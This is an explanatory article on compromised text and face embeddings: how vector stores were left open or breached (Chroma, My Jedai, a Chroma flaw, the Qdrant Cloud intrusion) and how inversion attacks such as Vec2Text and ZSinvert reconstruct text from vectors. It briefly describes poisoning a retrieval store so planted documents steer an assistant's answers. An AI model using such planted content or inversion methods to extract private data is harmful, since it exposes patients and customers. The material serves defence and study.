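# Compromised embeddings of input data in machine learning: exposure, tampering, loss of access and the legal consequences

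## What an embedding is, where it is kept and what depends on it

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model called an encoder computes from an input such as a sentence, a photograph of a face or a medical scan. The encoder gives similar inputs similar vectors, so a computer can find texts or faces that resemble each other by comparing their vectors. Chatbots that answer from a company's files, face recognition and much fraud detection work this way. Most of these systems store their embeddings and reuse them for months or years.

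Someone who gains access to stored embeddings can copy them, alter them or block others from using them. The harm depends on how much of the original input they retain, what other data was stored with them, and which systems rely on them.

### From an input to a vector

A medical note might read, "No discharge from the wound. Plan discharge on Friday." A text encoder first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned in training. Both occurrences of "discharge" start with the same vector. Each of the encoder's layers then adjusts every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it, so by the last layer the two occurrences have different vectors. Finally, the encoder combines all the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. A face encoder starts from pixels, but it also produces a single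 fixed-length list of numbers.

The encoder places similar inputs close together only because developers train it to. They give it pairs that belong together (a question and the passage that answers it, or two photographs of the same woman) and pairs that do not, and adjust its internal numbers until the matching pairs lie closer together than the others. Which inputs count as similar therefore depends on the training pairs. A text encoder can easily put "fracture seen" close to "no fracture seen", because both are about fractures.

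The numbers in an embedding look meaningless to a person because the information is in the pattern as a whole. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language blog post on vector database security, used an encoder that produces 768 numbers per text and notes that no single number has a fixed meaning a person could read.

### Measuring nearness

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

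cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that an encoder gives only three numbers per text, and that it produces these:

- a = (2, 1, 2) for "chest pain on climbing stairs"
- b = (1, 2, 2) for "angina on exertion"
- c = (2, −2, −1) for "the car park closes at eight"

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a that is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and b and c also come out at 3. So:

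- cos(a, b) = (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / 9 = 8/9 ≈ 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees
- cos(a, c) = (2×2 + 1×(−2) + 2×(−1)) / 9 = 0, a right angle
- cos(b, c) = (1×2 + 2×(−2) + 2×(−1)) / 9 = −4/9 ≈ −0.44, about 116 degrees

The embeddings of the two heart complaints point in nearly the same direction, although the complaints share no important word, and the car park embedding points elsewhere. Doubling every number in the vector a would not change these results, because its length would double too and the results depend only on direction.

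Real scores are often much closer together than these. When Eric compared a question about a refund deadline with three invented refund policies, the scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, and these small gaps decided which policy came first. A cosine score is not the probability that a text is true or relevant. It is meaningful only between vectors from the same encoder, because a second encoder arranges its numbers differently, even if it also produces 768 per text. A hospital that changes its encoder therefore has to compute every embedding again from the source notes, which engineers call re-embedding.

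### One patient note in a hospital assistant

Doctors at a hospital might put questions to an assistant that runs on a language model. The model was not trained on the hospital's notes, so when a doctor asks a question, the system fetches the relevant notes and the model uses them to answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Mrs Larsen arrives with pneumonia, and the admitting doctor writes a two-page note. One paragraph reads: "Rash and facial swelling after amoxicillin, 2019." Software splits the note into, say, six passages of about a paragraph each. The encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the system writes six records to a vector store, a database that keeps embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query.

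Two nights later another doctor opens Mrs Larsen's file and asks the assistant whether she can have penicillin. The same encoder turns the question into a vector. The store selects the passages about Mrs Larsen that this doctor is allowed to read, ranks them by cosine similarity to the question's vector and returns the top few. The allergy paragraph ranks first even though it doesn't contain the word "penicillin", because it mentions amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the encoder places the two close together. The language model then receives the question and the retrieved paragraphs as ordinary text, and writes that Mrs Larsen has had a reaction and should get a different drug.

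The stored vectors determine which text reaches the language model, but the model never handles the vectors itself and cannot detect what was left out. The usual retrieval rule makes this worse because the store returns the k highest-scoring passages, where engineers choose k, and applies no minimum score unless somebody sets one. Eric gives the example of three passages that score 0.82, 0.76 and 0.61. The store returns the first if k is 1 and the first two if k is 2. If the allergy paragraph's vector is missing or wrong, the store still returns something, perhaps a paragraph on the antibiotics Mrs Larsen took last spring, and the model writes a fluent answer from that.

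This assistant keeps one vector per passage. Some search systems skip the averaging step and keep one vector per token. To score a passage, they find the most similar passage token for each token of the question, then add up the similarity scores. This helps with drug names and other rare words, which an average tends to blur. It also takes far more space, since a passage of 200 tokens at 128 numbers each needs 25,600 numbers, compared with 768 for a single vector. Keeping a vector for every token also generally gives more information to anyone attempting inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding.

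### What lies beside the vectors

A vector store rarely holds vectors alone. Because the language model needs text, each record usually contains the passage itself, or an identifier that leads to it in another database, along with metadata. In the hospital, the metadata would be the patient number, ward, author and date. Eric lists a document's version, its trust level, who may read it and its "tenant", meaning the customer or organisation that owns it where several share one store.

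Access labels of this kind protect nothing unless the search filters on them. In Eric's test with the refund policies, one company's genuine policy gave customers 30 days and another company's policy gave 365. Without a filter on the tenant label, the search returned the other company's document, which scored 0.80 against 0.72 for the right one. The filter removed that document before ranking. Eric then added an unapproved document with a 180-day deadline under the first company's label. It passed the filter and scored higher than the genuine policy, 0.78 to 0.72. The test used three invented documents and one question, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how often attacks succeed. The mechanism is general, though, because similarity does not depend on whether a reader has permission or whether a text is genuine.

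A system that searches everything and only then removes the results a user is not allowed to see can still leak information. Eric points out that the number of results, the response time or a gap in the list may reveal that a hidden document exists.

How much a thief learns depends on which fields are copied. Someone who copies whole records from the hospital's store can read about Mrs Larsen's allergy without knowing any machine learning. Someone who copies only the vectors has to recover the text or predict facts from them, usually with the same encoder or a good imitation of it, and even then may not know whose note it was. Using the vectors takes more effort and gives less accurate results, but that does not make them anonymous. Metadata can also do damage without the text, since a patient number next to "oncology" and a date is already a disclosure. An organisation that discovers an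 intrusion should therefore establish early on which fields were copied.

### Other places where embeddings sit

A face recognition system keeps a gallery of face templates, which are embeddings of the faces it is supposed to recognise. At a staff entrance, the encoder turns the camera's picture into a new vector, and the door opens if that vector is within a set distance of a stored one. Anyone who can alter the stored templates can therefore change who is let in.

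Shops and streaming services often hold a vector for each customer, computed from what they bought or watched, and recommend items whose vectors lie nearby. Banks can similarly represent payments as vectors and flag a transaction that falls far from an account's usual pattern. A history of pharmacy purchases can reveal a diagnosis even if nobody entered one into the system.

Many companies also run a feature store, a database of precomputed inputs for their models. A hospital might store the embeddings of its chest scans there and train a small classifier on them every few months. An altered vector in a feature store can therefore affect the next model trained on it as well as search results, and that model can remain affected after the record is corrected.

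People forget the copies of embeddings in caches and backups. A semantic cache stores the embeddings of earlier questions with their answers, and returns an old answer when a new question is close enough to an earlier one. Backups contain everything that was in the store on a given night, including notes that the hospital has since deleted. A hospital and a company may also split a model, so that the hospital runs the early layers on its own machines and sends the resulting vectors to the company, which runs the rest. The scans stay at the hospital, but the company receives their embeddings, often with one vector for each small patch of the image.

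### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm to data under three properties, and all three carry over to embeddings with some adjustment.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. For embeddings, it has to cover both the vectors and what a reader could work out from them. If a technician at an outside firm copies the hospital's backup to a private laptop, confidentiality is lost, but the assistant answers exactly as before and no doctor notices.

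Integrity means that the data are unaltered. An embedding has integrity if it is what the encoder computed from the true input and is still attached to the right record. Suppose someone swaps the vector of Mrs Larsen's allergy paragraph with that of a paragraph about her diet. Every word of her note is still correct, so a clerk who proofreads the stored text finds no mistake, but the question about penicillin now retrieves the paragraph about her diet. The major vector stores do not appear to have a built-in check for such a swap, so the hospital would have to re-embed the allergy paragraph and compare the result with the stored vector.

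Availability means that authorised people can reach the data when they need them. Embeddings can become unusable even when the store is working. If the hospital rents its encoder from a supplier and the supplier's service goes down at night, the stored vectors remain intact, but the assistant cannot convert new questions into vectors and so finds nothing. The night doctor can still read the patient record page by page, which is slower.

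### The OWASP list

A widely used checklist for this field comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks. In the list for language-model applications that OWASP (2026) released in August, "vector and embedding weaknesses" come ninth out of ten. According to Eric, the entry treats the embedding layer as a trust boundary, a line that data should not cross without a check, and names six risks:

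- leaks between tenants
- inversion
- membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the collection
- retrieval-time poisoning, where planted material steers the search
- retrieval jamming, where interference keeps the search from returning anything useful
- poisoning of semantic caches and of the software that removes duplicates

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* adds that the entry covers AI systems' memory and semantic search as well as RAG. It also says that in shared systems an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when the login controls work.

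The previous version, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, ranked the topic eighth and listed five risks: unauthorised access, leaks and contradictions between data sources, inversion, data poisoning, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour, such as a loss of empathy once it answers from documents. The security vendor Invicti considers the scope unchanged in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Eric's account, because membership inference, jamming and cache poisoning have no headings of their own in the 2025 text, and jamming is the first item in either version that is plainly about availability.

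Ninth place in the ranking is little reassurance. According to Invicti, three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and the remaining quarter from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ranking therefore reflects how prominent a problem is across the industry, and is a poor guide to how bad a compromise would be for a single organisation, such as a hospital. It also covers only applications that use language models, so it excludes the vectors a bank uses to detect fraud and the face templates used to control a staff entrance.

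## How outsiders have reached stored embeddings

In the documented cases, outsiders needed no knowledge of embeddings to reach a vector store. Security firms found stores that anyone on the internet could open. Researchers found a flaw that let a stranger take over a store's server. In late 2026, intruders used stolen credentials to get into a company that hosts vector stores for others.

### Stores left open to the internet

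A vector store is a program that answers requests over a network. On a developer's laptop, only the developer can reach it, so some makers ship their stores with the password check off and expect the developer to turn it on later. If somebody moves the store to a rented server with a public address and leaves the check off, anyone who finds the address can read the records and often change them.

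UpGuard (2025), which sells security services, measured how common this is with Chroma, a popular open-source vector store. In April 2025 it found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet. It requested a list of each database's collections, the groups into which Chroma sorts documents, and then their contents. About 35% of the databases (406) returned data. The rest either rejected the request or were empty. Some of the empty databases may also have lacked a password, so the share without protection was probably somewhat higher than 35%.

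Most of the 406 databases were experiments that held little unique data. But some were clearly in use, because 32% had five or more collections and the largest had 4,315. Several contained descriptions of flats and hotels in and around India, which a website would show to visitors anyway. One, which seemed to belong to a marketing service for online shops, contained customer support chats. UpGuard has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, so its finding that most of these databases were nearly worthless to a thief is fairly credible. The survey covers one product in one month, and the share of all Chroma databases that were open is unknown because nobody knows how many run on private networks.

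UpGuard also says that an anonymous visitor to such a database can write to it. In a demonstration it built, UpGuard uploaded misleading documents and removed correct ones, but it does not report that anyone had done this to the databases it surveyed.

One database did hold personal data, according to UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025). It belonged to My Jedai, a very small Russian company whose customers build their own chatbots by uploading documents. Many of its 341 collections were harmless, including mystical writings about elves and advice on romance, and random samples showed nothing alarming. The researchers then searched the text for "gmail.com" to find personal data, and found thousands of survey answers from 571 people in a programme for designers run by Canva, an Australian design software company. The answers included each designer's email address and country, details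 of their work, and their complaints about the programme. UpGuard confirmed that the addresses belonged to real designers. It notified My Jedai on 1 May 2025, and the company secured the database by the next day.

UpGuard could not establish why a Russian chatbot company had the survey. Its best guess is that a customer uploaded the answers to have them summarised. This could have happened without any failure in Canva's own systems, and the designers had no way of knowing that their answers were in a vector store on a server in Estonia. Other collections contained chats from Russian technology companies, with links to file servers and systems under development.

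Orca Security, which sells a product that detects exposed vector databases, examined databases of several brands, including Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma. It found databases open to anyone that contained national identity numbers, passwords, and patients' diagnoses, insurance details and photographs. Some held facial recognition records linked to employee profiles. One indexed a company's support tickets, in which customers had typed their passwords so that staff could investigate problems. Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms. Orca says it reported everything to the organisations concerned and to national response teams.

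Orca gives no counts or dates, so its findings show that such stores exist but not how common they are. If a company indexes all its support tickets, a thief can search them by meaning and find passwords with a query like "login details", without knowing how any customer worded the message.

Other kinds of database have been exposed in the same ways. Orca compares the problem to 2017, when researchers and attackers found tens of thousands of MongoDB databases open to the public. Older kinds of database still leak. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *European cloud giant Nextcloud exposes staff and clients in major data breach* that a misconfigured cloud database had exposed 367,000 records. The long-established remedy is to turn on authentication and keep the database off the public internet.

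### A flaw in the database software

Authentication does not help if an attacker can exploit the software before it checks the password. In May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer disclosed such a flaw in Chroma (CVE-2026-45829). Chroma's Python server acted on settings in a request before it checked whether the sender had permission, and those settings could make it run the sender's code. According to HiddenLayer's *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, this gave an attacker full control of the server process without a login.

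An attacker with such control can do much more than a visitor to an open store. The attacker can read or change anything that the server process can, which normally includes every collection. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports that the flaw could leak any sensitive information the server can reach. That may include the keys the server uses to call a rented encoder or open other databases. The flaw's public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

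The number of stores at risk is less clear. HiddenLayer searched for Chroma servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found that 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the flaw exists. But ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, says that servers using Chroma's newer front end, written in Rust, are not affected. The version number does not show which front end a server uses, so 73% is best treated as an upper limit, and it covers only servers that Shodan could find. Chroma's roughly 13 million monthly downloads are an even poorer guide, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

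HiddenLayer found the flaw still present in version 1.5.8. Version 1.5.9 followed, but ThaiCERT wrote on 21 May that the developers had not confirmed that it fixed the flaw. ThaiCERT advised administrators to take the Python server off the public internet, consider moving to the Rust front end, and watch for unusual model downloads. Organisations that run Chroma should check the developers' current advice, because a newer version may not contain a fix.

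ThaiCERT names no victims, so this case shows a route that was open to attackers rather than a known theft. According to ThaiCERT, the server rejects the malicious request and returns an error, but only after the attacker's code has run. An administrator who finds the rejected request in a log could easily conclude that the attack failed.

### Stolen credentials at Qdrant Cloud

Many organisations rent a vector store from a company such as Qdrant instead of running one themselves. Qdrant, a German firm, develops an open-source vector store and hosts it for customers on machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each customer gets a cluster of one or more machines that hold its database. The customer no longer has to manage the server's passwords and updates, but it depends on the host's security as well as its own.

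In late November 2026, intruders got into the systems Qdrant uses to manage these clusters. The Russian-language news report *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026) describes the notice Qdrant then sent its customers. The intruders had stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate internal operations. Software logs in with such credentials, so they often carry broad rights and nobody is present to notice an odd login. Qdrant has not explained how the theft happened.

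The stolen credentials gave the intruders administrator rights in part of the management systems. There they found more credentials, which gave them access to the machines that run customers' clusters. Qdrant's security team noticed suspicious activity on 3 December, at least two full days after the intrusion began.

The intruders could reach whatever customers kept in their clusters, including any source text stored beside the vectors, and Qdrant's user directory, which held names and email addresses. They had credentials that could read the directory, and Qdrant did not log such reads, so it cannot rule out that they copied it. Antipov reports no confirmed theft of data from the clusters, although the investigation was still going on when the report appeared on 6 December.

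The intrusion also caused an outage on 3 December. According to Antipov, the intruders kept interfering after the intrusion was discovered, and a change to a database's credentials disrupted Qdrant's web console and cloud API from 15:10 to 15:55 UTC. The change also stopped customers who run Qdrant's software on their own machines from downloading parts of it. The service recovered once Qdrant reset the compromised credentials. Antipov does not list searches in running clusters among the failures, so customers' applications may have kept answering questions during the outage.

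A customer who relied on public outage reports could have missed this. The tracker outages.live copies notices from providers' status pages, but its page *Qdrant Cloud* (2026) has no entry for those 45 minutes. It does list a notice from 19:53 UTC that evening about maintenance in six Microsoft Azure regions, during which some machines might restart and backups might be unavailable. The notice gives no reason for the work.

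Three days later Qdrant announced more disruptive work. In *Security maintenance* (2026), dated 6 December, it wrote that it was carrying out "urgent security maintenance" in Azure's Southeast Asia region and that every cluster there would be down for about 30 minutes while it replaced the underlying machines. This included clusters spread over several machines, which customers often pay for so that the cluster keeps running if one machine fails. outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud Azure eastus outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (2026) lists similar notices for five other Azure regions, with up to an hour of downtime in two of them. The notices do not mention a connection with the intrusion. The timing suggests one is possible, but urgent maintenance can have other causes.

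Qdrant revoked the compromised access, replaced credentials, restricted network access to the affected systems and extended its logging. It asked customers to do three things:

- replace the API keys of their clusters, which are the long passwords that programs use to log in
- check whatever logs they had for connections they did not recognise
- look for unexpected changes in their databases

Qdrant also warned its customers about fraudulent messages offering help with the breach, and said its staff would not ask for passwords, keys or payments. The warning matters because a fraudster could use a list of Qdrant's customers and their email addresses to write such messages.

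The public does not know who the intruders were, how many organisations they affected or how much data they took. Qdrant also has not said how far the intrusion reached customers who keep their databases on their own machines and only manage them through its platform. Qdrant's *Data Processing Agreement*, under which it sent the notice, lists embeddings among the personal data it stores. It also states that Qdrant does not intentionally process special categories of data, such as health data, and leaves responsibility for them to the customer. A hospital would therefore have to work out for itself which patients' notes were in its cluster. It may have little time to do so, because the agreement gives Qdrant 48 hours to report a breach to customers and the hospital may have notification duties of its own.

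### What an investigation can prove

Access is usually the easiest part to prove. An open store returns its data to anyone who queries it, so UpGuard showed that an outsider could read the My Jedai database by reading it. At Qdrant, the intruders used stolen credentials, which left enough evidence to confirm that they had administrator rights.

Copying is harder to prove because it leaves the original unchanged. The only evidence is a record made at the time, such as a log of read requests or of the amount of data that left the network. Many operators log changes but not reads, because a busy store handles so many reads that the log would soon grow large. Even a complete log may not prove copying, because a thief with valid credentials can collect data through ordinary searches that look much like the application's own.

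The statement "we found no evidence of copying" is therefore only as good as the logs behind it. Suppose that before looking at any logs, an investigator thinks it equally likely that an intruder did or did not copy the data. Suppose also that the logs would reveal copying nine times out of ten and would never raise a false alarm. If they show nothing, the probability that the intruder copied the data falls to

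(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. If nobody logged reads, the investigator also finds nothing, but the probability stays at 50%. The numbers are invented, but Qdrant's user directory is in the second situation: without a log, finding no trace of copying is no reassurance.

Alteration leaves a trace in the data, but finding it requires something to compare the data with. An altered vector looks like any other list of numbers, so Qdrant's advice to look for unexpected changes is hard to follow by eye. A customer can compare the store with a backup made before the intrusion, but "late November" is a vague date for choosing one, and records that staff have updated since the backup will differ as well. Re-embedding the stored text would expose a swapped vector, but not the replacement of both a passage and its vector, because the new vector would be correct for the false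 text. To find that, the hospital would have to check the patient records from which it built the store. If an intruder altered a vector for a day and then restored the old one, only a log of writes could reveal the change afterwards, provided the intruder had not been able to edit the log too.

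## Reconstructing text from its embedding

A thief who has only the vectors must invert them to recover the text. Since 2023, researchers have done this with short texts, in some tests recovering nearly all of them word for word. Later attacks need much less preparation, but those that need the least usually recover only the subject of a text and some of its wording, and lose many of the names and dates.

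### Inversion as a search

Encoders run in one direction only, from text to vector. But an attacker who can run the same encoder can guess a text, embed the guess and measure how close the result is to the stolen vector. If E(x) is the embedding of a text x and v is the stolen vector, the attacker is looking for the text x that makes

cos(E(x), v)

as large as possible. A cosine of exactly 1 all but confirms the guess, because two different texts very rarely share an embedding.

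Trying every possible text is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000³², or about 10¹⁴³, different sequences of just 32 tokens (about two dozen English words). Inversion is feasible because almost all of these sequences are gibberish that a language model would never generate, and because similar texts have nearby embeddings, so a better guess usually gets a higher score.

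A vector has room for the wording of a short text. Picking one token out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so 32 tokens take about 480 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576 bits. But developers train encoders to capture similarity rather than to store sentences, so only experiments can show how much of the wording, if any, a vector retains.

### Vec2Text, step by step

The best-known attack is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) presented in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker needs the stolen vector, access to the encoder that produced it, and a large collection of texts with their embeddings from that encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) gives the size of this collection as 5 million texts. The attacker can build it by running public web passages through the encoder, so none of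 the texts has to come from the victim.

With this collection the attacker trains two language models, one to guess and one to correct. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The guessing model turns the stolen vector into a first text.
2. The encoder embeds that text.
3. The attacker subtracts the new vector from the stolen one, which shows in what direction the guess is off.
4. The correcting model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better text.

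Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, up to 50 times in the main experiments.

Reconstructed text can contain factual errors even at a cosine of 0.99. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The text from the first round had his name right but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and scored 0.85. The second version scored 0.99 with the right year, but it had the wrong day and a town called "Egeland". The third differed from the original by one comma, and the fourth matched it.

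On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with the freely available encoder GTR-base, the attack's first guess never matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% of its guesses did. When the attack also used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues from those closest to the stolen vector, it recovered 92.0% of the passages word for word. This result made embedding inversion famous, and it holds for short passages of the kind on which the attack had trained. On web passages of the same length, embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the attack recovered 60.9%.

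The quality of the first guess hardly affects the result. When Morris and colleagues started the attack from random tokens, or from the word "the" repeated 32 times, it still recovered about half of the texts exactly, compared with 51.6% from a proper first guess. The recovered wording therefore comes mainly from the stolen vector.

### What counts as a recovery

Studies of inversion report several different scores, and a high one can hide a serious mistake. Suppose that the original text is "Mrs Larsen had a rash after amoxicillin in 2019", and that three attacks produce the reconstructions below. Word F1 measures how many words the two texts share. It combines precision (the share of reconstructed words that are in the original) with recall (the share of original words that the attack recovered):

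F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Word F1 | Same medical meaning | Right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Jensen had a rash after amoxicillin in 2019 | no | 0.89 | yes | no |
| Mrs Larsen had no rash after amoxicillin in 2019 | no | 0.89 | no | yes |
| Larsen: amoxicillin rash, 2019 | no | 0.62 | yes | yes |

All three attacks failed by exact match. The first two reconstructions each have eight of the nine words right, so their precision and recall are both 8/9. The last has only four words, all correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 4/9. It gets the lowest score but does Mrs Larsen the most harm, because it is the only one that links her to a true medical fact.

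Two other common scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100, have the same weakness. BLEU counts short runs of words that the texts share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Cosine similarity is no better at detecting the false "no rash", because an encoder can easily place a statement and its denial close together.

### Attacks that need less

Collecting millions of embeddings takes time, and it costs money if the encoder is rented. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the requirement to at most 1,000 leaked texts with their vectors. The attacker first trains a text generator on 150,000 public texts, using a different encoder that runs on the attacker's own machine. This training takes about three hours on one GPU.

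The leaked pairs then serve to convert the victim's vectors into the attacker's. For each leaked text the attacker has the victim's vector and can compute a local one. The attacker looks for the grid of numbers W that brings the victim's vectors, once multiplied by W, as close as possible to the local ones:

minimise the sum of ‖e_victim × W − e_local‖² over all leaked pairs

Least squares, the method used to fit a straight line through points on a graph, gives W in a single calculation. The attacker can then multiply any other stolen vector by W and pass the result to the generator.

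With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L score of about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. Much of the error comes from the generator, which scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, where no conversion was needed. On a different kind of web text from the generator's training data, the score for text-embedding-ada-002 fell to 19. ALGEN recovered names, places, dates and numbers poorly, with an F1 of about 22 out of 100. A single leaked pair reveals very little. Chen and colleagues emphasise that it is enough for a score of 10, but random vectors scored 7.

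Zhang and colleagues' attack, ZSinvert, requires the stolen vector and the ability to run the victim's encoder, but no pairs of texts and embeddings from that encoder. An ordinary language model writes a text token by token, and at each step it proposes 30 continuations for each of up to 30 unfinished texts. The encoder embeds all of them, and the attack keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector. It then repeats the search among paraphrases of the best result. Finally, a correcting model merges the candidates into one text. The attacker trains this model once, in ten minutes, and can reuse it for any encoder.

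ZSinvert reached a word F1 between 50 and 60 out of 100 on 32-token web passages, taking about 90 seconds per passage on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked information, depending on the encoder. This was a lenient test, because a reconstruction counted if it leaked any information at all about the original. But some reconstructions revealed an email's main point. For example, an email congratulating a colleague on a promotion to "MD" came back as garbled congratulations on becoming an MD.

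ZSinvert tries up to 900 candidates per token, so one pass over a 32-token text takes about 28,000 embeddings. This is easy to run on the attacker's own machine but slow and conspicuous with a rented encoder. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about 2,180 queries per stolen vector. Its attack first scores candidates with a local encoder and sends only the most promising ones to the victim's encoder. Each response provides a new text-vector pair, so the attack can refit a conversion like ALGEN's to the vector it is inverting as it generates text.

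Without any leaked pairs, Zero2Text reached a ROUGE-L of 26 on web passages and 25 on biomedical texts, both embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. ALGEN scored 15 and 14 in the same test. Vec2Text scored only 9 on the web passages, but Kim and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 pairs instead of millions, so its low score does not contradict the 92%. One of their examples shows what a score in this range can look like. The original described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The reconstruction named BACnet and its purpose correctly but added that it was the most widely used protocol in the industry.

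In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Han Xiao of the encoder developer Jina AI reconstructs text without querying the encoder during the attack. Guided only by the stolen vector, a model fills in 32 blanks at once and then revises them, taking eight passes in total. The company that rents out the encoder would therefore see nothing unusual. But someone first has to train the model on 2 million texts and their embeddings from that encoder, and each encoder needs its own model.

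Xiao's headline figure, 81.3% of tokens correct, comes from the training data, and Xiao warns against reading it as a test result. The best exact-match rate was 13.1%. Xiao attributes the gap between this attack and Vec2Text partly to a lack of feedback, because the attack never embeds its own output to check whether it is close to the stolen vector.

| Attack | Needed besides the stolen vector | Encoder queries during the attack | Result |
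|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, Morris and colleagues | about 5 million text-vector pairs | yes | 92.0% exact at 32 tokens |
| ALGEN, Chen and colleagues | up to 1,000 text-vector pairs | none | ROUGE-L 41, or 19 on unfamiliar text |
| ZSinvert, Zhang and colleagues | no pairs | about 28,000 per pass | word F1 50–60 |
| Zero2Text, Kim and colleagues | no pairs | about 2,180 | ROUGE-L 26 |
| Masked diffusion, Xiao | a model trained on 2 million pairs | none | 13.1% exact at best |

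The studies used different texts, encoders and scores, so the results in the last column cannot be used to rank the attacks. They do show that no attack has yet matched Vec2Text's accuracy without the preparation Vec2Text requires. An attacker can now find out what a stolen collection is about with little effort, but to recover the exact sentences they still have to train a model for the encoder in question, and they will probably fail with many longer texts.

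### When the thief does not know the encoder

All these attacks assume that the attacker can use the victim's encoder or has texts paired with the vectors it produced. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the victim used can narrow the possibilities by checking the length of the stolen vectors. For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces vectors of 1,536 numbers, and Mistral's mistral-embed produces vectors of 1,024. But many encoders produce vectors of the same length. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) uses 13 freely available encoders, six of which produce vectors of 768 numbers.

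This attack identifies the encoder without stolen vectors. The attacker sends a question to the search system and notes which documents it returns. The attacker then runs the same question over the same documents with each candidate encoder and compares the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents across both. If each encoder returns three documents and two of them are the same, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The attacker rules out any candidate that scores below 1.

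When the system returned three documents per question, each of 1,249 ordinary questions, out of 7,433, was enough on its own to tell all 13 encoders apart. So was each of the 11 strings of random letters that Raelijohn and colleagues tried, probably because encoders share no training on nonsense. The attack does not reconstruct any text, and it works only if the attacker has the documents and the right encoder is among the candidates. It can therefore work against a public help desk that searches published manuals, but not against an assistant that searches only confidential patient notes.

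A thief with enough stolen vectors may not need to identify the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one without any pairs of vectors known to represent the same text. It relies on the idea that encoders trained on similar tasks arrange meanings in similar patterns, even though the numbers in their vectors differ. This is a little like matching two unlabelled maps of the same country by the distances between the towns.

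The attacker needs a collection of stolen vectors, an encoder of their own, and a rough idea of the hidden texts, such as that they are in English. In the main experiments vec2vec trained on a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different texts. The training rewards a translation that meets three conditions:

- a second network, trained to spot translated vectors, cannot tell them from real ones
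- a vector translated into the other space and back returns to where it started
- vectors that were close together before translation are still close together afterwards

To test the result, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector was closest to the right text's vector out of 8,192. On texts like those in training, it was in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. Medical records were much harder to match. For translations from GTR-base to an encoder called E5, the success rate fell from 84% to 1%, although the average cosine similarity to the right vector barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Only translations between closely related encoders still matched every record.

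Once the vectors are in a known space, the attacker can apply a method such as ZSinvert. Jha and colleagues say that this yields enough information to classify documents and infer attributes, a more modest claim than recovering their wording. An unknown encoder therefore makes it harder to read Mrs Larsen's note, but does little to stop an attacker from learning what kind of records a store contains.

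### A test on two commercial encoders

Most of the best-known results concern older encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained the attack separately for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages.

Elaasar and Lopes then tried to reconstruct 800 texts in each of five categories. The general instructions came from a collection of requests that people might type into a chatbot. The researchers found the health-related instructions by searching the same collection for words such as "symptom" and "hospital". A language model reworded the general instructions to produce the paraphrased ones. The other two categories were Wikipedia passages and short pieces of program code. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of one short sentence.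 The table gives the percentage that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
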